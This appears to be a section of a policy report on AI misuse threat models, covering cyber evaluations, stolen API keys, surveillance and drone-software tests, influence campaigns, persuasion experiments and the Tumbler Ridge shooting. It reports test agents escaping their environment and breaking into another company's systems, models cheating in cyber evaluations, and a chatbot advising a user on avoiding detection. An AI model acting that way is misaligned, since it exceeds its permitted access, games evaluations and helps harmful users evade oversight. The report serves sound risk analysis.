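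The same version of Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six longest single-skill tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. Those tasks could no longer measure improvement, but a test of a complete attack still could. If an agent got each of 32 steps right 95% of the time and couldn't retry, it would finish about 19% of attacks. At 98% per step, it would finish about 52%. An improvement that barely shows in a test of one skill can therefore more than double the number of completed attacks. Real agents can often retry a failed step, so the difference would usually be smaller.

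Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, since 6 successes out of 10 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt and expects recent models would do better with more. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Evaluators therefore need to check how a model reached the end of a range before they count the attempt as a successful attack.

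The ranges also don't test phishing or other ways of getting in, because they begin after the attacker has gained access to the network. AISI notes that the ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so an intruder who sets them off does as well as one who doesn't. The Russian group's main advantage was rewriting malware faster than defenders could learn to recognise it, which wouldn't help on such a range. AISI plans to add active defences.

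Tests of this kind can become dangerous. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any malicious user telling them to. A misuse threat model begins with a person or group that wants to cause harm, so it doesn't cover this case, and a monitor that watches only customers' accounts would miss it. ETN reports that evaluations by Anthropic and Meta have also gone wrong, and that AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions by agents during 122 controlled tests. Developers need a separate threat model for such cases, one that treats the AI model itself as the actor.

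### Attackers outside the monitored traffic

Anthropic's evidence about attackers comes mainly from activity on its own services. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private server never appears there, and someone who uses a stolen key appears as the key's owner.

The security company Bitsight studied thousands of posts on 16 criminal forums between February and August 2026. Mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026). Forum members ranked models by how readily they complied with requests, and some removed the safety training themselves. Jailbreaks of commercial models were still the most popular topic, and discussion of them grew by about three-quarters, so attackers had not abandoned the services that developers can monitor.

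Bitsight also found a trade in stolen keys. One seller offered an automated attack tool that ran on them, so the owners of the keys paid for the attacks. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but Bitsight could not verify this.

Forum discussion is an uncertain guide to what people do. Over the same period, discussion of AI rose by 45% and mentions of ransomware fell by 49%, but that does not show that ransomware attacks halved. Bitsight thinks that police action and a move to private channels explain part of the fall. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* describes criminals running modified models on their own machines, which gives them less reason to buy access or ask for help in public.

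The people who remain on forums may be the less capable ones. Sophos found buyers asking one another for help with basic setup. Check Point Research (2026) observed that forum members mostly typed unstructured prompts, whereas the attackers in its documented cases gave their agents carefully prepared instructions. Rapid7 (2026) warns that some criminal AI services are just public models sold at inflated prices. Forum studies therefore probably overrepresent beginners and salespeople, and developers' published cases probably overrepresent remarkable operations. A skilled group that uses an open-weight model and doesn't discuss its work on forums would be missing from both.

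Stolen and resold access also makes it harder to link the activity developers do see to individual attackers. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) reports that one unauthorised reseller of Claude had 881 users and passed their requests through a shared pool of accounts. An investigator looking at one of those accounts might mistake the work of dozens of people for that of one unusually versatile attacker. This is a problem for the study of 832 accounts, which treats each account as one actor. Conversely, a French-speaking hacktivist in Anthropic's September report spread their work over many stolen keys for a month, so each key was used for only part of the campaign.

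The lack of monitoring for open-weight models matters more as those models improve. In July 2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap stays that small, a developer will have only about half a year to watch how attackers use a new ability before they can get it from an unmonitored model. AISI cautions that open-weight models may not match the latest jump in ability as quickly.

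Attackers' mistakes are another source of evidence. In October 2026, *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the security company SOCRadar had found seven exposed servers linked to two ransomware groups. The servers held conversations with AI systems as well as stolen passwords and ransomware. Such discoveries over-represent careless criminals, but they don't depend on a developer noticing the misuse. If some of the messages went to a developer's models, the developer could check how many of those conversations its monitors had flagged, which would be a rare direct measurement of the monitors' sensitivity.

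## Surveillance and conventional weapons: from observed misuse to new tests

*Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests of whether models can locate people and write software for weapons. It notes that cybersecurity and biology are among the best-studied areas of AI misuse, but that "most of modern conflict occurs in more conventional realms", where adversaries try to find one another and make ordinary weapons more accurate. Anthropic published the tests on 10 September 2026, the same day as its report on misuse cases, and the two documents show how a developer can revise its threat models after finding real misuse.

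### What the investigators found

Two of the seven areas in the misuse report are surveillance and conventional weapons. Across all seven, Anthropic lists actors such as suspected state-sponsored groups, commercial spyware vendors and politically motivated individuals. The surveillance work included systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents, and the weapons work included software for aerial drones. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude misuse report*, links the spying, weapons-software and distillation cases to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. (Distillation means training one model on another's answers.)

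Anthropic says real actors were "successfully using models" to develop software for guiding weapons. This is good evidence that the models helped with programming, but weak evidence that anyone ended up with a better weapon, because code that works on a computer can fail on a drone in the wind. Similarly, the existence of a system for tracking dissidents doesn't show how many people its operators found. Anthropic cut off these users' access to Claude, but that doesn't delete any code they had already saved.

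The report's headings also understate how much surveillance there was. The Russian espionage group from the previous section is listed under cyber operations, but it also gained access to live camera streams, copied private WhatsApp conversations in bulk and stole software for a drone's vision system. A count of only the cases filed under surveillance or weapons would miss all of this.

### Tests of finding people

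For the first test, Anthropic generated social media posts from two fictional protest movements, one in Mexico City and one in Kolkata. In 200 tasks, models had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person and whether that person was a target, a target's associate or a bystander. Mythos Preview did best at both. The posts were repetitive and sounded unnatural, so Anthropic uses the scores to compare models rather than to measure how well they would do with real accounts.

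Anthropic scored the models with F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's answers that are correct) with recall (the share of correct answers that it finds). F1 gives equal weight to missing a target and wrongly naming a bystander. A police force willing to arrest everyone on a list might care only about missed targets, so a model with a mediocre F1 score could still suit it well. An evaluator worried about such a police force should report missed targets and wrongly named bystanders separately.

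In the second test, models guessed where 6,000 real photographs were taken, without using search tools or the location data stored in the files. Mythos Preview's median error was 37.0 km. Haas and colleagues reported in 2024 that the best players of GeoGuessr, a game about recognising places from street images, have a median error of 151 km. The comparison is rough, because the players saw different images and could look around the scene.

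Mythos Preview placed 23.7% of the photographs within 1 km of their true location. This is more worrying than an error of 37 km, which is too large to lead anyone to a person's home. Anthropic had removed images that were impossible to place, such as extreme close-ups, so the rate for everything a person posts online would probably be lower.

In the third test, models with a search tool tried to locate the homes of 1,697 Twitter users from a week of each user's posts. The posts dated from 2010, and Anthropic checked that the models had not memorised them. Mythos Preview's median error was 20.1 km, compared with 727 km for always guessing New York City.

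For 135 users, or 8%, at least one of the six models guessed a location within 1 km of home. This overstates what an attacker could achieve, because someone with six different answers wouldn't know which was right, and Anthropic attributes 23 of the successes mostly to luck. Another 95 of these users had revealed where they lived by mentioning details such as a street or a student residence. But Anthropic restricted the models' searches to protect the users' privacy, which may have lowered the scores.

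### Tests with simulated drones

Anthropic then had models write flight software for a simulated small drone. The models worked without internet access or human help, and could revise their code after each flight. In the main test, the drone had to hit a vehicle that the simulator had already identified as the target. Opus 5 did best; its drone hit the vehicle in 20% of 540 launches.

That average depends heavily on how many easy and hard situations Anthropic included. There were nine situations, with 60 launches each. Opus 5 hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle 80% of the time, which accounts for about 48 of its roughly 108 hits. It hit a drab vehicle only 8% of the time, and no model could consistently hit one that was camouflaged, evasive or surrounded by decoys. The results for each situation are therefore more informative than the average.

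Two more tests covered dropping an object on a target and navigating when satellite positioning was jammed or falsified. All the models were fairly good at hitting a stationary target, but none succeeded at the hardest navigation task.

| Result | Mythos Preview | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Kimi K3 (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs: median error | 37.0 km | 181 km | 384 km | 385 km |
| Photographs placed within 1 km | 23.7% | 18.0% | 9.9% | 16.7% |
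| Twitter users' homes: median error | 20.1 km | 21.7 km | 31.3 km | 26.4 km |
| Simulated drone strikes, all situations | 13% | 20% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Simulated drops within 5 m of a stationary target | 92% | nearly all | 92% | 83% |

Mythos Preview was much better than Opus 5 at working out where photographs were taken but worse at guiding drones. A developer that kept its strictest protections for Mythos would therefore leave its best model for guiding drones less protected. The surveillance and weapons cases also involved only Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

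How far the open-weight model, Kimi K3, lags also depends on the measure. Its median error in locating photographs was about ten times Mythos Preview's, but it placed 70% as many within 1 km of the correct spot. In the drone-strike test, it was far behind. Blocking these requests on Claude therefore probably limits access to drone guidance more than to photo location, since anyone can already download a model that locates photos fairly well. Anthropic warns that the gap in weapons work will eventually close too.

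Anthropic calls the drone results "a floor rather than a ceiling", because a real user could look things up, correct the model's mistakes and test real hardware. That is a fair description of how well a person and a model might do together in the simulator, but it is less convincing for real drones, because the simulated world looks much simpler than a real road. Anthropic acknowledges that nothing can replace hardware testing for equipment that has to work on a battlefield.

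None of these tests measured uplift directly. Evaluators could measure it for surveillance by recruiting volunteers who agree to be found, then giving some trainee analysts a model and others only ordinary search tools. They could compare how many hours each set of analysts needed per correct identification and how often they named the wrong person. Evaluators would mainly want to know whether the model makes the work possible at all for a small group with no analysts, and how many more people it lets each analyst investigate for a state.

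### From cases to classifiers and rules

Anthropic documents some of the links between its cases and its later decisions. It says it focused the weapons tests on drones because its investigators had found people misusing models for drone work, and that it introduced new classifiers to detect and block weapons requests after finding such misuse. It expects these filters to be imperfect because much of the same engineering has civilian uses.

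The link between the surveillance cases and the tests of finding people is less certain. The fictional protest movements resemble the real cases involving dissidents, which suggests that those cases influenced the tests' design. But Anthropic calls its tests only "complementary" to the misuse report. The two were published on the same date, and the researchers could have started work on the tests before the investigators found anything.

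Anthropic next revised its rules for customers. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, says the new policy draws on patterns of misuse in weapons development, surveillance and influence operations. The revised *Usage Policy*, which takes effect on 12 November, prohibits putting weapons on drones and building or operating software for weapons, including for targeting and fire control. It also prohibits tracking people without their consent, exposing anonymous users to harm them, and improving tools for banned surveillance. Police may not use Claude to suggest whom to investigate or arrest.

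Anthropic describes most of the changes as clarifications, and the earlier record largely supports this. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) said the company already restricted surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring. In March 2026, ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a universal prohibition on weapons development. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* reports that the weapons rules now explicitly cover guidance and control software.

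A ban on weapons development therefore existed before Anthropic announced its new weapons classifiers. The main gap was probably detection, since a rule does little to stop people who intend to break it unless someone is looking for them. The more detailed wording could still help investigators and classifier designers understand more clearly what to look for.

Unlike a frontier safety policy, the usage policy applies no matter how few people a user might harm, and its penalties fall on the user, who may lose access. Anthropic attached no capability threshold to the new tests, so a model that hit the simulated vehicle on 60% of launches would not automatically trigger stronger safeguards.

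### Why these harms drew less testing

Anthropic doesn't explain why these harms have received less attention, so any explanation is an inference. The main reason is unlikely to be that they are hard to measure. The Twitter data had been public since 2010, so evaluators could have tested models on it years earlier. Drone simulations take more work but don't require a laboratory.

Severity thresholds explain more of the neglect. A drone attack that kills three people falls far below them. Even if a company added up many such attacks, as Meta does with fraud, counting deaths would miss a surveillance system that kills nobody but frightens thousands of people out of protesting.

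Surveillance and conventional weapons are harder to test for misuse because both have lawful uses. Most governments have renounced biological weapons, so evaluators can treat a model's ability to help make one as a danger whoever the user is. But armies legally use drones, and police can have legitimate reasons to locate someone. In a public statement about the Pentagon, Anthropic called partially autonomous weapons, such as those in use in Ukraine, vital to defence. A high score on a drone test could therefore alarm some readers and make others want to buy the model.

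Anthropic's usage policy allows contracts with certain governments to set different restrictions if the company judges the safeguards adequate. Whether a request counts as misuse can then depend on who the customer is, which a classifier can't determine from the request alone. Governments can also push back against restrictions. In February 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to ConductAtlas (2026). Developers that want military contracts have a reason to avoid defining such work as misuse, although this doesn't prove that any of them skipped tests for that reason.

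### Whether existing controls are enough

A sceptic could argue that society already controls the dangerous parts of both activities. Governments restrict explosives and weapons exports, privacy laws limit who may collect personal data, and guidance software is harmless without a drone and a payload. Anthropic partly agrees, writing that access to materials and manufacturing equipment will remain an important constraint for now.

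On weapons, the argument is strongest for a lone attacker in a peaceful country, who would struggle to get explosives. It is weaker for an armed group in a war zone that already has grenades and can buy consumer drones. Such a group may lack only engineers, and a model could relieve that shortage.

The argument is much weaker for surveillance. Anthropic replies that secrecy has protected people less than the cost of the analysts needed to search and compare the available data. Much of that data is free, cheap to buy or already held by intelligence agencies. In its statement about the Pentagon, Anthropic points out that the US government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. A law against stealing data doesn't limit the analysis of data bought legally.

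A typical task in the account-linking test contained about 37,000 words, which Anthropic estimates would take an analyst 2.5 hours just to read. Mythos Preview produced a full assessment in about 11 minutes. At those rates, one analyst would need more than a year of 40-hour weeks to read 1,000 files, while a single copy of the model would assess them all in about eight days. The assessments would contain mistakes, so a careful agency would have to check them, but a careless one could skip the checks and let innocent people bear the consequences.

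Weapons controls therefore still provide some protection, but data controls don't cover the step that AI makes easier. To protect people from surveillance, lawmakers would also need to restrict what agencies and companies may do with data they hold lawfully.

### The danger of following the last report

Real cases of misuse are a good reason to revise a threat model. After Anthropic's investigators found people using models for drone software, it would have been foolish to keep testing only biology and cyberattacks. But if developers choose each year's tests from last year's cases, their own monitoring can distort their view of which threats are common.

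Suppose 100 people a year seek help with guiding armed drones and another 100 with guiding underwater weapons. If monitors catch 20 of the first group and 5 of the second, the developer sees four times as many drone cases. It then builds a better drone classifier, which catches 60 the next year, so drone cases outnumber underwater ones by twelve to one even though the two groups are still the same size. If the drone builders then moved to an open-weight model, the developer would see fewer cases and might wrongly conclude that the threat had passed.

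Anthropic's preference for publishing novel cases counteracts this a little, because another drone case may no longer seem novel. The company also names possible threats beyond its recent cases, including better sensing and guidance in space and undersea warfare. It admits that its location tests mostly cover finding people in large cities and don't show how precisely a model could locate someone on a battlefield in near-real time.

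Developers could set aside a fixed part of their testing budget for harms that nobody has yet reported. Whenever investigators find a new kind of misuse, developers could also check whether it was already on their test list. If most new kinds were missing, they would know they were relying too heavily on past cases.

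## Influence operations: expected persuasion and observed campaigns

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway public opinion or politics by people who hide who they are or what they want. AI could help such an operation by arguing more persuasively than humans do, or by making the campaign cheaper to run, regardless of how good its arguments are.

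Suppose a government wants voters in a neighbouring country to oppose a trade treaty. Under a persuasion threat model, it has chatbots discuss the treaty with voters one at a time, and the hard part is changing their minds. An evaluator should measure people's opinions before and after a conversation and compare the model with skilled human persuaders. Under a labour-saving threat model, the government already has a propaganda office whose staff translate material, invent commentators and write to editors. The evaluator should measure how much more the office produces with a model, and whether editors and readers believe the results are genuine.

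Monitors would also have to look for different things in each case. Chatbots that argue with voters would generate thousands of long conversations about the same treaty. The propaganda office's traffic would look more like ordinary office work, such as translations, batches of short comments and progress reports. A classifier for false political claims would miss much of this traffic.

### Expectations before the 2024 elections

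Axios' *OpenAI says its tools were used in foreign influence campaigns* (May 2024) described "supercharging misinformation efforts" as a key risk of generative AI, though it was still unclear who would use the tools and how. Straight Arrow's report *OpenAI* said the US Department of Homeland Security expected Russia, Iran and China to try to influence the presidential election with AI. It also cited an estimate by Clarity, a machine learning firm, that deepfakes and other AI-generated content had increased by 900% in a year. That estimate measures how much content was made, which could rise tenfold without many voters seeing any of it.

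The government was right to expect attempts. In the same month, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* described campaigns that had used its models to write comments and articles, invent names and biographies for fake accounts, translate text and fix simple code. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds actors from Russia, China, Iran, and Israel attempting to use* lists five campaigns, two from Russia, one each from China and Iran, and one run by an Israeli company. None attracted much genuine engagement, and some operators gave themselves away by accidentally posting messages from the AI system. KQED's *OpenAI Thwarts Influence Operations by Russia, China and Israel* reports that Ben Nimmo, who investigates such campaigns for OpenAI, said AI gave operators more volume and better translations but did not solve the problem of distribution.

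Josh Goldstein, co-author of the PPOu framework, warned in GZERO Media's *Generative influence* that people "should not over-index" on these findings. The five campaigns were only the ones that one company had caught. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (October 2024) added more cases but came too early to cover the last weeks before the American election.

Neither report could show whether AI changed how anyone voted. Researchers would need to know how many voters saw the material and how much it persuaded them. Studies of ordinary political advertising give some idea of the second figure. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites 59 randomised experiments in which adverts had small effects whatever the message, sender or audience. To swing an election, AI propaganda would therefore have to persuade people much better than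 adverts do or reach a very large number of them. The campaigns that OpenAI found in 2024 showed no sign of such reach.

### How OpenAI rates a campaign

OpenAI rates campaigns on the Brookings Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and describes how far a campaign's material spreads. Material in the lowest category stays within one community on one platform, while material in the highest leads to a policy change, some other concrete action or a call for violence.

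| Activity | How far it spread | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Five campaigns reported in May 2024 | little genuine engagement | 2 or lower |
| "Bogus Bylines": social media comments | little engagement | 2 |
| "Bogus Bylines": articles | almost 100 published or syndicated by about a dozen outlets | 4 |
| "Dark Clark" | taken up by traditional media, with public comment by politicians | 5 |

The scale measures spread, so a high rating does not mean anyone believed the material. It also applies to the campaign as a whole, so a campaign could reach Category 5 with little help from AI, as seems to have happened with Dark Clark.

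### Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines

OpenAI described both campaigns in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026. Dark Clark was a Russian campaign that mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. It is named after "Mia Clark", the invented head of a front organisation called the Social Research Center. The centre employed real people in Latin America, who interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently without knowing whom they worked for. Much of what it published was their own research rather than AI-generated text, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

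The operators also claimed to have posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. According to WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet afterward reported that one school had held such an event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

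In Bolivia, the group spread a fake recording in which an official seemed to say that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water. The government denied this, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian report based on NBC News. The denial shows that officials thought the rumour worth answering, but they may have answered it before many people believed it.

CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the operation was the first Category 5 campaign OpenAI had disrupted. Yet the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. They also used it for some forged documents and audio scripts, but the events in Peru depended on impersonating officials and on an old quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians. Without AI, the operators could probably have achieved much the same result by doing more of the writing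 themselves.

AI probably contributed more to Bogus Bylines, the Iranian campaign, although OpenAI gave it a lower rating. The operators invented seven Western journalists, used ChatGPT to polish long articles, and pitched the articles to editors. Most were about the war between the United States and Iran. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) dates the articles from July 2025 to October 2026 and describes the outlets as small to medium. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the language seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar Iranian operation would have found this much harder a few years ago.

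Some of the almost 100 articles were much harder to place than others. Middle East Monitor published at least 21 under four of the false names, but one persona posted in a community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts beforehand. Getting an article past an editor is much better evidence that AI helped than posting on an open site. Evaluators could test whether AI helps with this by adapting the invoice-fraud trial so that consenting editors judge fake pitches alongside genuine ones.

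The campaign's social media comments drew little engagement, so better arguments would have made little difference. OpenAI found that campaigns that placed stories in established media appeared to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts. CoinGape, a cryptocurrency news site, reports the same pattern across 30 operations that OpenAI has studied since early 2024 in *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations*. Monitors should therefore watch closely for users who write to editors under several names, even if each article looks harmless.

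### What operators' own reports are worth

Both groups used ChatGPT to write internal reports, which gave OpenAI an unusual view of their work. The reports were evidence of who controlled the Russian front organisation, because they discussed salaries and the hiring and firing of its staff.

They were much less reliable about results. The Russian operators asked the model to find incidents they could take credit for, even ones they had played no part in. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* adds that internal reports appeared to use misleading calculations to inflate the campaigns' success. Suppose an operator places 100 articles in outlets with 50,000 readers each and reports an audience of five million. If 300 people opened each article, the real audience would be at most 30,000.

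Operators have a reason to exaggerate when their pay or next contract depends on results, and OpenAI thought the Iranian campaign looked like the work of a commercial contractor. Investigators should therefore treat each claim as a lead to check. For the Peruvian schools, the local news report confirms that an event happened, but investigators still have to establish that the operators caused it and that the Polish politician was reacting to it. OpenAI could not corroborate all of the Russian group's claims. Publishers and social media companies can often supply better evidence of impact because they have the readership figures.

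The reports also helped OpenAI catch the group, as Linvill points out. A more careful group that wrote its reports without AI would be harder to find, so the campaigns OpenAI discloses probably overrepresent operators who use AI for their office work.

A developer that finds a campaign may see only part of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that operators may use several AI models at different stages. In August 2026, OpenAI exposed a Russian campaign to promote the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be a community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI's models had written promotional social media posts but not the institute's website, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. Investigators started with the posts and found copied academic papers and an index that flattered Russia. The Council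 on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that the institute also listed at least three of the Council's current and former experts, who had never heard of it.

### AI against expert persuaders

These campaigns provide little evidence about whether AI can persuade people, because their operators mostly used it for other work. Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasion directly in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

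| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in agreement compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | none | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | about 16 hours of paid research, plus training against the AI | 9.7 points |
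| AI models | instructions to persuade with information | about 13 points |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues. The best persuaders could earn prizes of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, those who talked to the AI model gave 21.3 pence more than the control group. Those who talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years gave 6.6 pence more than the control group.

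The AI models' main advantage seems to have been how much they could write. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI models to roughly human speed and length, the models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. A propagandist using such a model would therefore have little incentive to make it accurate.

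When the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

### From one conversation to a whole public

The participants were paid volunteers, and the political conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A covert campaign first has to find people who will talk to a stranger for that long. Suppose 2% of the people it contacts have a full conversation. If each of them shifts by 13 points and nobody else changes, the average shift among everyone contacted is about 0.26 points. At the later figure of 1.9 points, it is about 0.04. These averages don't measure how many people would vote differently.

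The experiments may be more informative about costs. At the £140 an hour paid in the study, a canvasser costs at least £23 for each ten-minute conversation. At the price Zhang quotes for the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, which the study did not test, six replies of 294 words would cost less than one US cent to generate. A model that only matched elite debaters could still be useful to a campaign, because a small group could afford thousands of conversations that it could never have paid people to hold.

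Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations have begun using AI for two-way text conversations with voters. A legitimate campaign could help researchers measure the effect of these conversations by choosing at random which voters receive AI messages. The researchers would then survey both groups, including voters who never replied, so that the result reflected reach as well as persuasiveness.

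### Two decisions about persuasion

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 because it did not meet the framework's criteria. The company said it would instead address the risk through its rules for model behavior, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The company said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people.

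OpenAI's approach suits the campaigns it has caught. Testing a model's persuasiveness before release would not have exposed a propaganda office that used ChatGPT to write to its superiors, but investigators found it. The campaigns also support OpenAI's judgement about severity, since none came near its threshold for severe harm and most had little visible effect. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI found no evidence that a Chinese campaign against American data centres had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity.

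But investigators can find a new ability only after someone has used it, and only if it leaves recognisable traces. Google DeepMind's threshold gives it a reason to test for manipulation before release. Hackenburg and colleagues have since shown that researchers can measure at least one-to-one persuasion in text, and that AI can persuade better than every group of people they tested. Their work began after both companies had decided, so it doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong in April 2025. But leaving persuasion out is now harder to justify on the grounds that nobody can measure it or that AI adds nothing new.

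Google DeepMind's threshold has a different weakness. It requires severe harm, which depends on how many people a manipulator can reach, and an experiment with paid volunteers can't measure that reach. Both companies could repeat the same persuasion experiment with each major model and publish the results, while their investigators recorded how many real people each campaign drew into conversation. If that number rose, OpenAI would have good reason to put persuasion back on its list.

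## Lone attackers: when a flagged user is reported to the police

A propagandist or a hacker uses a model to get work done. Someone planning a school shooting may not need a model's help but may still talk to a chatbot about violence. The developer then has a possible warning and must decide whether to tell the police.

### The account that OpenAI banned

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educator at the local secondary school, where police found her dead, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026).

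OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier but had not referred it to the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that an automated system detected the account in June 2025, and that human reviewers then considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated calling the police. British Columbia has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the safety team recommended calling the police and the company's leaders overruled it.

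OpenAI referred an account to the police only if it indicated "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). OpenAI's reviewers saw no credible and imminent planning in the shooter's account. The company added that reporting too readily also does harm, because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and raises privacy concerns.

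The reviewers may have applied this test correctly. An attack eight months away is not imminent in any ordinary sense, and if Van Rootselaar had not yet chosen a time or place, her conversations could not have revealed one. In that case, the problem was the test, which excluded anyone who was dangerous but still undecided.

The ban didn't keep her off ChatGPT either. After the police named her, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching returning users had missed. Banning a user without telling anyone else reveals to the user that the company has noticed, and it may also stop the company from seeing what the user does next.

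OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. O'Leary writes that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred, that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, and that OpenAI would refer the June account if it found it today. But OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, still describes the test as "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". If that test now covers an account banned eight months before an attack, OpenAI must be reading "imminent" much more loosely than it did in 2025.

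The letter, dated 26 February, says OpenAI brought in experts to refine the criteria "several months ago", apparently before the shooting. If the new criteria were in use by then, OpenAI could have applied them to its recent bans for violence and might have found this account in time. In the letter, OpenAI promises periodic checks of the automated thresholds, direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return, but doesn't promise to reread old cases. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised for not alerting the police. DW reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

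### Intent matters more than capability

In two attacks in 2025, investigators reported that the attacker had used an AI chat system. On 1 January, a serving US special forces soldier shot himself in a vehicle as it exploded outside a Las Vegas hotel. The explosion slightly injured seven people. The local sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called it the first case he knew of on American soil in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI replied that the model had given only publicly available information, along with warnings. On 17 May, a man died when his car bomb exploded outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, injuring four others. The FBI said that records from an AI chat program showed that he had researched explosives. It also accused another man of shipping him chemicals.

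A chatbot probably did not remove the main obstacle in either case. The soldier had military training, and the Palm Springs bomber needed materials as well as information. At Tumbler Ridge, the attacker took guns from a family safe, according to US court filings.

ChatGPT still gave Van Rootselaar some help. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026) summarises two investigations by the magazine Mother Jones. In September, the magazine reported that ChatGPT had described the effectiveness of a shotgun in a classroom and advised her on how to avoid being flagged. In November, it reported that the chatbot had praised an ammunition device she had made and suggested improvements. This may not have made the attack possible, but a chatbot that responds warmly to someone's preparations could strengthen their resolve, which an uplift trial wouldn't measure.

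The threat model for lone attackers differs from the one for mass-casualty weapons. With biological weapons, evaluators ask whether a model makes a beginner more capable, and a classifier can target a fairly narrow body of dangerous knowledge. Many lone attackers are already capable enough, so the useful signal is intent. Intent is hard to filter for because people also discuss shootings when they write thrillers, study history or try to cope with having survived one.

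Evaluators can still test part of this before release. They could script users whose conversations become more violent over several weeks, then check whether the model discourages or helps them and when the filter raises an alert. Frontier safety policies give developers little reason to run such tests, because eight deaths is far below OpenAI's threshold of thousands.

### The arithmetic of rare attackers

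Even a very good filter will mostly flag people who would never attack anyone. Suppose that a chatbot has 1.2 billion users, that 100 of them will attempt an attack in the coming year, and that a filter flags 99% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

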